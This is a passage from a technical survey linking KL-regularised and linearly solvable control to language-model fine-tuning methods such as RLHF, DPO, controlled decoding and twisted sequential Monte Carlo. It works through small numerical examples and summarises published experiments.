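We get the inferred policy as θ approaches −1 and the soft Bellman equation as it approaches 0. Positive values make the agent avoid risk. At θ = 1, the gamble counts as −1.33 and the agent takes it only 21% of the time. The family comes from fitting the policy to the posterior with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order, here 1 + θ, and equals the KL divergence at order 1. Ito and Kashima prove that if every action has a certain outcome, the same policy is optimal for every θ, so the randomness that the penalty adds to the agent's choices doesn't interact with its attitude to risk. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) establishes a corresponding result in continuous time, for both risk-seeking and risk-averse agents, if the problem satisfies a matching condition.

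Rényi divergences had entered this field earlier, for a different purpose. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, let the agent choose its transitions freely, as in an LMDP, but replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence that has a parameter α. If we define z as exp((1 − α)V/β), the equation stays linear:

z(s) = exp((1 − α)r(s)/β) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

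For α below 1, the values are those of an ordinary LMDP with β replaced by β/(1 − α). Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary LMDP, while a positive α makes the policy cautious and a negative α makes it risk-seeking. At α = 1, the values are those of the passive dynamics.

The problem can also be interpreted as a game. For positive α, the agent proposes transition probabilities and an opponent picks the actual ones, incurring a penalty for any departure from the proposal. The penalty shrinks as α rises, so the agent has to be more careful. For negative α, the other player helps the agent.

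Dvijotham and Todorov call the ordinary LMDP risk-neutral, whereas Levine calls the same kind of equation risk-seeking, because they have different agents in mind. An agent that can choose its transitions maximises an expected total and is neutral about risk. For an agent that can't, the same calculation overestimates the chance of lucky transitions. Raising α makes an agent of the second kind more cautious, but the equation still includes control that the agent doesn't have.

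### Noise in continuous systems

In continuous time, the equation is linear even though the agent can only push, but other restrictions apply. The KL penalty for a push depends on the noise, so halving the noise σ makes the penalty for every push four times as large. With one motor this hardly matters, because the designer can choose β to compensate. Todorov suggests raising the state costs instead, as long as the desirabilities don't become too small for the computer. It matters more with two motors, because an engineer would usually want to set their penalties separately. If one motor has noise of size 1 and the other 0.1, the penalty for the same push is 100 times as large on the quieter motor, and no choice of β changes that ratio.

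The noise must also act only in directions the agent can push. This condition fails for a boat whose engine drives it forward while waves knock it sideways. Todorov considers this a more significant limitation than the required KL penalty, since it rules out any disturbance that the controls couldn't have caused.

When time moves in discrete steps, even a noisy motor isn't enough. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a counterexample with one variable and one step. A version with convenient numbers is

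x₁ = x₀ + u + w

where the noise w has variance 1, the reward is −x₁²/2 and β is 1. Without a push, x₁ is normally distributed around x₀ with variance 1. Tilting this distribution gives a normal distribution around x₀/2 with variance 1/2. The agent can move the mean to the right place by choosing u = −x₀/2. But it can't reduce the variance, because it has to choose u before it knows w, and a random push would only add more. The linear equation gives the correct push here and overstates the value by 0.15.

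The discrepancy vanishes as the steps get shorter, which is why the continuous-time equation is exact although its discrete approximations aren't. For example, with the same reward and a noise variance of 0.01, tilting reduces the variance only to 0.0099.

Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, show that an agent would need to see the noise w before acting to achieve the tilted distribution exactly. It could then draw the total push from the right distribution, subtract w, and apply the rest, which would satisfy every requirement of the linear equation. Applied to systems like this one, the original formulation therefore implies a controller that reacts to noise before it occurs.

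### Ways around the assumption

Ito and Kashima solve this problem by changing the default. They take a deterministic system, in which the current state and the agent's input determine the next state, and define the default as the system's behavior under random inputs. Because the agent controls the input directly, it can produce any reweighting of the default transitions, so the linear equation is exact. With continuous inputs, a deterministic controller would have infinite divergence from the default, so the optimal policy must be random. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the optimal policy is the standard optimal feedback rule plus normally distributed noise.

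They tried this on a simulated cart balancing a pole. The agent could apply any of 21 forces between −20 and 20 newtons, and it estimated the desirability of the resulting states from 5,000 sampled paths. The cart started 2 metres from its target with the pole leaning by about 29 degrees. Across 50 runs, the policy kept the pole balanced around the upright position, though the cart and pole continued to fluctuate. The method cannot model outside disturbances such as gusts of wind, because all the randomness comes from the agent's own inputs. This is therefore another case in which the outcome of each action is certain.

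Bušić and Meyn keep the wind. They split the state into a part that the agent controls and a part that belongs to nature. Given the current state, the two parts move independently:

P(s,s′) = R(s,x′) N(s,n′)

Here x′ and n′ are the next values of the controlled part and nature's part. The agent chooses R and is penalized for its divergence from a default R0, while N is fixed. The best R is R0 reweighted by exp(v̄/β), where v̄ is the soft value averaged over n′. This is the soft Bellman equation again, so the eigenvector method no longer works.

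Their replacement starts with no weight on the reward, so the default policy is optimal and every state has the same value. They then increase the weight gradually, which has the same effect on the policy as lowering β. At each weight, a linear equation for the current policy gives the rate at which the values change, so a standard differential equation solver can track the solution. This yields the optimal policy for a range of weights. *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes* (2016) shows that the problem is still convex.

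In Bušić and Meyn's example, a drone has to reach one corner of a 15-by-15 grid under five possible wind patterns, which makes 1,125 states. The wind pattern has a 5% chance of changing at each step. Computing the policies for the whole range of weights took less than an hour on a laptop. Far from the target, the drone seemed to make less effort, most likely because it was waiting for a favorable wind, which it could use but not control.

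Todorov's own remedy is to convert an ordinary MDP into an LMDP, solve that, and convert the answer back. For each state, he looks for a state reward q(s) and passive dynamics p(·|s) that give every original action its original reward (with β equal to 1):

q(s) − KL( P(·|s,a) || p(·|s) ) = r(s,a) for every action a

These equations are linear in q(s) and log p, and under a mild condition they have one solution. After solving the LMDP, he replaces the ideal transition probabilities in each state with those of the nearest real action.

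He tested this on a machine with 100 levels of wear, which costs more to run as it wears out. At each of 50 time steps, the owner chooses one of ten levels of spending on repairs, and the machine then gets better or worse partly by chance. The approximate values matched the true ones with an R² of 0.993. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, compared with 64% more for a random policy.

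These are good results, but they come from one problem, and Todorov had no bound on the error. Rawlik and colleagues object that the method turns a problem with a finite set of actions into a continuous one, and that it doesn't apply when the states or actions are already continuous.

The construction can also make values too high, but never too low, because the converted agent can do everything the original agent could, for the same reward, and many other things as well. Suppose that in some state the agent has no choice, and a coin toss gives it either +2 or −100. The true value of that state is −49. If the passive dynamics are those of the coin, q is 0 and the converted value is ln(½e² + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 1.31. An agent that relied on the converted values would therefore choose to enter that state over a certain reward of 1.

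## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the same problem

When a language model writes text, each token leads deterministically to a different next state. Choosing next-token probabilities is therefore the same as choosing transition probabilities, as an agent does in an LMDP, so the linear equation is exact.

The passive dynamics correspond to the reference model's token probabilities. A state is terminal once the model generates a token that ends the text. The reward model scores only complete responses, so every earlier step has a reward of 0. Stiennon and colleagues applied no discounting.

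With no reward before the end, the factor exp(r/β) in the linear equation equals 1 for every unfinished text, which leaves

z(prefix) = Σ_a π0(a|prefix) z(prefix + a)

z(complete response) = exp(r/β)

As in any LMDP, we can also write z as an average over complete paths that follow the default policy:

z(prefix) = E_0[ exp(r/β) | prefix ]

Here the paths are the ways the reference model might complete the text. The best probability for the next token is then

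π*(a|prefix) = π0(a|prefix) z(prefix + a) / z(prefix)

To find the probability of a whole response y, we multiply these factors together. Each intermediate z appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / z(prompt)

This is the tilted policy from the one-step problem, with z(prompt) as the normalising constant Z. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call it a contradiction that developers fit the reward to whole responses, as if each were a single action, then train the model token by token. The cancellation shows that the whole-response and token-by-token descriptions have the same optimum.

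Text also never returns to an earlier state, because each step makes it longer. We can therefore solve the equations by working backwards from the complete responses, instead of solving them simultaneously as we must in a maze.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The reference model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, then adds x or y with equal probability. The reward is 1 for "Bx" and 0 for every other response, and β is 0.5.

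The weight exp(r/β) is e², or 7.39, for "Bx" and 1 for everything else. Working backwards gives z(B) = ½ × 7.39 + ½ × 1 = 4.19 and z(A) = 1, so z at the root is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4.19 = 1.32. The optimal policy starts with B with probability 0.1 × 4.19/1.32 = 0.32. After B, it picks x with probability 0.5 × 7.39/4.19 = 0.88. The probability of "Bx" is therefore 0.32 × 0.88 = 0.28.

Tilting whole responses gives the same figure, 0.05 × 7.39/1.32 = 0.28, without considering the tokens separately:

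| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.45 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Ay | 0.45 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Bx | 0.05 | 1 | 0.28 |
| By | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

The optimal policy triples the probability of B even though B earns no reward by itself. The soft value is 0.14 before the first token, 0.72 after B and 1 after "Bx". Rafailov and colleagues show that the increase in soft value from a token equals β times the log of the ratio between the token's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. The increase is 0.58 for B and 0.28 for x, so the first token gets about two thirds of the credit for a reward that arrives only after the second.

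### One penalty per token or one per response

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They say they penalise each token, but their written objective has a single penalty for the whole response. The two are the same by the chain rule. In the example, the first token's divergence is 0.179 nats. The second token's divergence is 0.328 nats after B, which the policy chooses 32% of the time, and zero after A. The expected sum is 0.283 nats, which is also the divergence between the table's two probability columns.

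Discounting breaks this agreement. The policy at each step is still an exact tilted policy, but the product of these policies is no longer the tilted policy for the whole response. With a discount factor of 0.5, the soft value of B counts as 0.36 when the policy chooses the first token, and the probability of B drops from 0.32 to 0.19. No change to β would have the same effect. "By" and "Ax" both have zero reward, so a penalty on whole responses keeps "Ax" nine times as likely as "By" for any β, as under the reference model. Discounting makes it about 18 times as likely. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted objective of this kind for step-by-step reasoning. Rafailov and colleagues note that training from human feedback typically uses no discount.

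The agreement also fails if training penalises each token without regard to the tokens that follow. Choosing B leads to further divergence at the second token. If the training algorithm ignores that divergence, B appears to be worth its expected reward of 0.88 instead of its soft value of 0.72, and the policy chooses B 39% of the time. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that standard implementations subtract the penalty from the reward at each step instead of adding a separate term to the loss. This avoids the problem because the algorithm then credits each token with all the rewards and penalties that come after it.

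*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) deliberately changes the per-token penalty, weighting it by the original model's certainty at each token so that the new model can explore more freely where the original was less certain. This worked better than the standard penalty in experiments on adding long numbers. The weighting amounts to using a different β at each prefix, so the weighted penalties don't add up to the divergence of the whole response, and the tilted policy is no longer the optimum.

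An entropy bonus also adds up over tokens, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* points out that a model can increase it just by writing longer responses. A KL penalty doesn't reward length this way, because the expected divergence at each extra token is never negative.

### Too many prefixes to solve

The two-token problem has three equations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books by 24 tokens, each chosen from 50,257. A passage has 50,257²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹¹², possible continuations, nearly all of them nonsense. By comparison, Todorov's router map had fewer than 200,000 nodes. There are too many prefixes to compute and store a number for each one.

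The optimum can be estimated by sampling, without listing the prefixes. Ziegler and colleagues did this in a test where the reward was known exactly because it came from a program that classified text as positive or not. For each passage, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β). They then compared the estimated optimum's reward with the reward that reinforcement learning had achieved at the same divergence. After two million training continuations, the trained policies' rewards were still well below the optimum's, though longer training closed most of the gap.

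Making the comparison at larger divergences would have required too many samples. If a policy diverges from the reference by 10 nats, its responses are, on geometric average, e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Tens of thousands of samples from the reference might therefore include only a few of the responses the policy typically produces, and each prompt needs its own set of samples.

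In practice, developers train a network to approximate the solution. Direct preference optimisation and some decoding methods still use the exact formulas, but without solving the equations for every prefix.

### How the penalty reached language models

Dymetman traces the training objective from the control theory of Kappen and Todorov to Ziegler and colleagues. An important step between them was *Sequence Tutor* (2016), in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues developed a program for composing melodies. They began with a neural network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. They wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key, and trained a copy of the network to earn that reward, with a penalty for diverging from the original. They explicitly described this as KL control, citing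 Todorov, and observed that the next state is determined by the notes so far.

The main reason for the penalty was that neither the data nor the reward was a reliable guide to good music by itself. Earlier work had used training on data only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned. The penalty was meant to preserve that knowledge and keep the melodies varied. When a network was trained on the music rules alone, the original network rated its choices almost as improbable as notes picked at random. Including the original network's probabilities in the objective nearly eliminated excessive repetition, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

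The experiment provides less support for the exact form of the penalty. One of the three versions rewarded notes to which the original network assigned high probability, but left out the entropy term of the KL divergence. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from the best version with the full penalty. Jaques and colleagues also derived the method for whole sequences but trained it with a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten notes ahead counted for about a thousandth of its value.

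Jaques then applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). The chatbot learned from a fixed collection of past conversations, with signs such as the user's sentiment as the reward. A model trained this way can't try a new reply to see how people react, so its value estimates are noisy for replies that the data don't cover. Choosing the reply with the highest estimate then tends to select one whose estimate is too high. The penalty kept the chatbot close to realistic replies, for which the estimates were more likely to be accurate.

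Ziegler and colleagues followed these two papers and gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, like an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model's text within the range where the reward model is valid. It also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Without a penalty, the model trained for positive sentiment produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When they used the penalty, they allowed the model to diverge from the original by 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, or 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

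A coding error once reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty continued to favour natural language. The instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The text was readable, and the penalty did little to discourage it because the reference model could already write fluent text of this kind.

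Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons, while Ouyang and colleagues gave only one, to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. In the earlier work on melodies, the original network supplied most of the knowledge and the reward corrected its unwanted tendencies. By 2022 the purpose of the penalty had narrowed mainly to protecting against a faulty reward.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tasks despite the relative-entropy penalty, and they tried to repair this by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. The penalty couldn't have prevented these losses directly because it measures divergence only on the training prompts, which in this case came from customers.

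Developers of reasoning models have since questioned whether they need the penalty. Dymetman cites work that drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, considers the penalty as a way to keep the model exploring. The team tried a penalty toward a moving average of the model's recent weights, but found it simpler to adjust the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability.

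### Agents that use tools

When a language model can search the web or run programs, some of its text comes from those tools. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) discuss this case only in a footnote to *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. They note that the next state is still deterministic if the tool always gives the same output for the same call, as a calculator does. If the output is random, they suggest estimating its probabilities from samples.

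Samples do solve the problem of unknown probabilities, but they don't make the equation linear again. Suppose that in the two-token example, B is a call to a search engine, which returns a useful page (x) or a useless one (y) with equal probability. The model chooses only the first token. B is now worth its expected reward of 0.5, and the optimal probability of calling the tool is

0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.23

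The linear equation still gives 0.32, because it assumes that the model can make the search succeed 88% of the time.

A developer could make this mistake without writing down the equation, by collecting transcripts from the reference model, reweighting them by exp(r/β), and training a new model to imitate the result. Successful searches get most of the weight, so the new model calls the tool 32% of the time. Reinforcement learning on reward minus penalty avoids this error because it averages the rewards from successful and failed searches in their true proportions.

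The penalty still counts only the tokens that the model writes, not the tool's output or a user's replies in a conversation. Because nobody can predict those replies with certainty, the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained in 2019 already fell outside the linear case.

### Penalising actions instead of wording

Two different strings can make an agent do the same thing. For example, a model might request a database query with a block of structured data or with a line that looks like a function call, and the same query runs either way. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, study a penalty on the operation the agent carries out, which they call a semantic action, rather than on the string that requests it. The probability of a semantic action is the total probability of all the strings that produce it.

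The chain rule relates the two penalties:

KL(strings) = KL(actions) + E_π[ KL(wording, given the action) ]

If the reward and everything that happens next depend only on the action, departing from the reference model's wording adds to the penalty and gains nothing. The optimal policy therefore keeps that wording for each action, so the last term is zero and both penalties lead to the same choice of actions. Mu and colleagues note that this result fails if the reward depends on the wording, if the discount depends on the number of tokens, or if the model makes further decisions before the action is complete.

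A trained model is rarely optimal, so in practice the difference can be large. Suppose the reference model uses each of the two query formats half the time, and training leaves the new model using only one. The string penalty is 0.69 nats per query, or about 35 nats over 50 queries, although the agent does exactly what it did before. This change alone could use up a fixed KL budget. The equation also shows that the string penalty is never smaller than the action penalty, so a low divergence between strings guarantees a low divergence between actions. A high divergence between strings may reflect only a change of format.

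An action penalty requires summing the probabilities of all the strings that produce each action, and there are usually far too many. Mu and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments, on simple web-page tasks, by giving every available action its own single-token code. This also made the problem small enough to solve the soft Bellman equation exactly, so they could compare a small trained model, Qwen3.5-2B, with the true optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could make such a comparison only approximately. Mu and colleagues trained the model under six harnesses (the prompts, tools and control logic that connect a model to its task). Training reduced the error in the model's relative preferences among actions by 69% to 90%.

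These preferences depended heavily on how the harness presented the task. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in the model's input without changing their contents. The best action in every state stayed the same, but the model's most probable action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A training penalty on actions doesn't prevent this, because it measures divergence only under the training layout.

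The reference model's actions also depend on the harness. One of the six harnesses only added instructions to the prompt. The available actions and their effects stayed the same, but the best achievable reward minus penalty was sometimes higher because the instructions changed what the reference model tended to do. The default policy can therefore change even when the reference model's weights are fixed.

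Coding agents can write almost any command, so Mu and colleagues sorted their outputs into broad categories such as inspecting files, modifying them and running commands. They used these categories to analyse agents, not to train them. A training penalty based on these categories could not distinguish fixing a bug from deleting the test that reveals it, since both count as modifying a file.

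## Training and decoding methods built on the exact solution

We can compute the numerator of the tilted policy, π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), for any response y, but the normaliser Z is difficult because it is an average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might write. As with desirability, sampling gives poor estimates of Z when β is small. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards under the reference model follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Each prompt also has its own Z. The methods that use the formula differ mainly in how they handle Z.

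### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes Z by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Solving the tilted policy for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π0(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log( π*(y₁)/π0(y₁) ) − β log( π*(y₂)/π0(y₂) )

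This difference is all that a model of human preferences requires. In the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer y₁ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). DPO replaces the reward difference with the right-hand side above, and π* with the network π that it is training. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₊)/π0(y₊) ) − β log( π(y₋)/π0(y₋) ) )

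where people preferred y₊ to y₋. Developers don't have to train a reward model or generate any text during training. They only need the probabilities that the two networks give to responses already in the dataset.

In the two-token example, "Bx" has a reward of 1, "Ax" has a reward of 0 and β is 0.5, so people should prefer "Bx" with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The tilted policy makes "Bx" 5.6 times as likely as the reference model does, and "Ax" 0.76 times as likely. The difference inside σ is then

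0.5 × ln 5.6 − 0.5 × ln 0.76 = 0.86 + 0.14 = 1

The predicted preference is now correct, and the average loss is at its minimum of 0.58. The implied rewards, 0.86 and −0.14, are both too low by β log Z = 0.14, but this does not affect the comparison.

If people prefer one response 80% of the time, the rewards differ by ln 4. At β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the other then have to rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

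DPO remains useful when generating new text during training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes research agents trained with DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. The developers had an agent attempt each task several times, used another language model to score the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs.

### Values for single tokens

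The derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, but *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that the trained model also encodes a value for every token. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities. The optimal policy in the soft Bellman equation has the same form, with Q/β as the exponent. Any language model is therefore optimal for some token-level reward, and its logits are the corresponding soft Q-values divided by β (if we count β log π0 as part of the reward). The sum of the token log-ratios over a response, multiplied by β, equals the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt. The two responses in a preference pair share that soft value, so it cancels when they are compared, and the token-by-token derivation gives the same loss.

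DPO can therefore learn which tokens matter from judgements of whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token log-ratios of a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B model picked out both errors. This is only an illustration, and many different token rewards imply the same preferences between whole responses.

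*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the same log-ratio to measure whether each step taken by a tool-using agent makes progress. The optimal log-ratio at each step equals (Q − V)/β even when a tool's output is random. But the step values then no longer add up to the final reward, because chance variation in the tool's output also changes how much reward the agent can expect.

A developer can also search for the most probable response instead of sampling one. By the same connection, that response maximises r + β log π0, as Todorov found for paths. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. On 256 Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial texts improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over keeping one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered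 the win rate.

Developers had also noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the responses people preferred. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, log(π/π0) equals −KL(π0||π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Before DPO, developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes them typical of its output, so their average log-probability then has to fall. In the two-token example, "Ax" and "Ay" make up 90% of the reference model's output, and both are about a quarter less likely at the optimum.

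### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss doesn't control which responses gain that probability. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so a model can make both responses less likely by the same factor without changing the loss. Suppose the reference model writes two equally good responses about half the time each, and a third response once in a billion times. The data contain only the first two. A model that writes the third response half the time and the others a quarter of the time each has the same loss as the reference model, but its relative entropy from the reference model is 9.7 nats.

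In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger version. If the reference model never writes the third response, a DPO policy can have almost exactly the right implied rewards for the other two and still have infinite divergence from the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning calculates the penalty on the model's own samples, so it would penalise the third response. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the divergence of the optimal policy is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs data covering every response a policy might write, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only the policies near the reference.

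Because neural networks generalise, it can be an advantage that some responses are missing from the preference data. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the reference model is equally likely to write any of three responses, and the second lies halfway between the others in the features the model uses. If the data show only that people prefer the second to the first, training also makes the third more likely relative to the first, by twice as much on a log scale as the second. If the second becomes e² times as likely as the first, the third ends up with 87% of the probability, and both responses in the data become less likely than before. This is desirable if quality keeps rising along that line, but we can't tell from the data whether it does.

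An obvious remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the model changes, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues, because a dataset fixed in advance rarely covers enough. Song and colleagues propose a cheaper one called HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the original comparisons and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the current model, which nobody has to judge. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds for each result and GPT-4 as the judge:

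| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The extra penalty reduced the drift by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. But a drift of 49 nats is still nearly one nat per token for summaries of at most 53 tokens, and the win rates remained below those another study had reported for PPO. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

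*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also combines a fixed set of comparisons with a penalty on unjudged samples. It points out that this approach is limited because a single response can become far more likely than before even when the average divergence is small.

### Guiding a fixed model

Developers can also leave the reference model unchanged and apply the token-by-token formula during decoding, reweighting each possible next token by the desirability of the prefix it would produce. The normaliser is a sum over the vocabulary instead of over all possible responses, so a computer can calculate it at every step. Estimating the desirability of each candidate prefix is the hard part.

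In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a separate network to predict the average reward the reference model would earn if it finished the text from a given prefix. They add this value, divided by β, to the log-probability of each candidate token. The resulting policy is the exact optimum of an objective that applies the penalty only to the next token and assumes the reference model writes the rest. Mudgal and colleagues note that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses.

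The two-token example shows the difference. After B, the reference model chooses x half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. The optimal policy would choose x 88% of the time, at the price of some extra divergence. That gives three possible values for B:

| Value used for B | Value | Resulting probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if the reference model continues | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Soft value, β log z | 0.72 | 0.32 |
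| Average reward if the optimal policy continues | 0.88 | 0.39 |

Only the soft value gives the right answer in this case. The average reward under the reference model also gave 0.23 when B was a call to a search engine, and that was correct because the model couldn't influence the result. Here the model chooses the next token, and the guidance will help it choose well. After B, both Controlled Decoding and the exact policy choose x 88% of the time, so Controlled Decoding's only mistake is in the first token. That mistake lowers the expected reward minus penalty from 0.139 to 0.130.

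Average rewards do have a practical advantage. A developer can combine two rewards by adding their averages, which doesn't work for soft values. Mudgal and colleagues used this to make responses more helpful and harmless while limiting their length, and could change the balance between these goals without retraining.

The experiments used small PaLM 2 models from Google. When the reward was simply the length of the response, guiding each token gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than PPO or DPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved little on those methods. The value network worked better for choosing among blocks of text. In this approach, the reference model writes several blocks of up to 32 tokens, the program keeps the block with the highest value, and the process repeats. In the length test, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as generating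 50 complete responses and keeping the best. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it still fell short of choosing among complete responses, partly because the value network agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71% for the reward model.

A value network trained only on the reference model's text also gets few examples of the good responses it is meant to guide the model towards. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, therefore use the network to guide the generation of new text, train it again on the results, and repeat. With four responses per prompt and two rounds of training, the guided model beat the unguided one in 77.5% of GPT-4's judgements on dialogue. Their target, though, is the average reward under the optimal policy (the last row of the table), which leaves out the penalties the policy incurs along the way. More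 rounds could therefore turn an underestimate of the value into an overestimate.

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a value network by using a small model already tuned on preferences. If the small model is optimal, the soft value of a prefix is, up to a constant, β times the log-ratio of the prefix's probability under that model to its probability under the model's own reference. The method uses this log-ratio to guide a tree search through the text of a larger, fixed model, which raised the average reward of Llama3-8B's summaries from 1.89 to 2.19. The value is exact only for the small model, because desirability depends on which reference model finishes the text. The search also looks for the best response instead of sampling from the tilted policy, so β no longer determines how far the result drifts from the default policy.

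### Resampling partial texts

In guided decoding, errors in the estimated values distort the final distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that keeps many partial texts at once, can correct them. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a "twist" function ψ estimates how promising each prefix is. At every step, the reference model adds a token to each text, and the program weights the text by ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix). The program then resamples the texts in proportion to their weights, copying some and dropping others. For the final token, the true exp(r/β) replaces the twist in the numerator.

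Zhao and colleagues prove that the best twist for a prefix is proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of that prefix. This average is the desirability z, which satisfies the same linear equation. In the two-token example, about 900 of 1,000 texts would start with A and 100 with B. With z as the twist, each B has a weight of 4.19/1.32 = 3.18 and each A has a weight of 0.76, so about 318 texts start with B after resampling, as the exact solution requires.

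If the twist wrongly uses the average reward, as in Controlled Decoding, it is e, or 2.72, for B and 1 for A, and the first resampling leaves only about 232 B's. But the final weights divide by the same twist, so they average 4.19/2.72 = 1.54 for texts that start with B and 1 for the others, which raises the share of B back to 32%. Multiplying the average weights of the two steps gives 1.17 × 1.13 = 1.32, the correct Z. This estimate of Z is unbiased for any twist, provided no twist is zero where it shouldn't be. Poor twists can still cause errors when there are few texts, because the program may drop a good one before its reward becomes clear.

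The estimates of Z can also show how close another method has come to the tilted policy. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, and a related calculation that uses an exact sample from the tilted policy gives a value that is too high on average. The gap between the two is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, one in each direction, between the sampler and its target. Zhao and colleagues propose using such bounds to check whether PPO has dropped some of the responses it should produce. They also found twisted sampling effective for eliciting undesirable text from a model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling in missing passages. Twisted sampling requires the model to generate many texts in parallel for every prompt.

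### Regression on the reward

When developers have numerical rewards instead of preferences, they can fit the formula by ordinary regression, adjusting π to reduce the squared difference between β log( π(y)/π0(y) ) and r(y) − β log Z. One way to remove the normaliser Z is again to use two responses. REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) does this by fitting the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards.

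Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward so that they know Z in advance. They replace each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, which gives

Z = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

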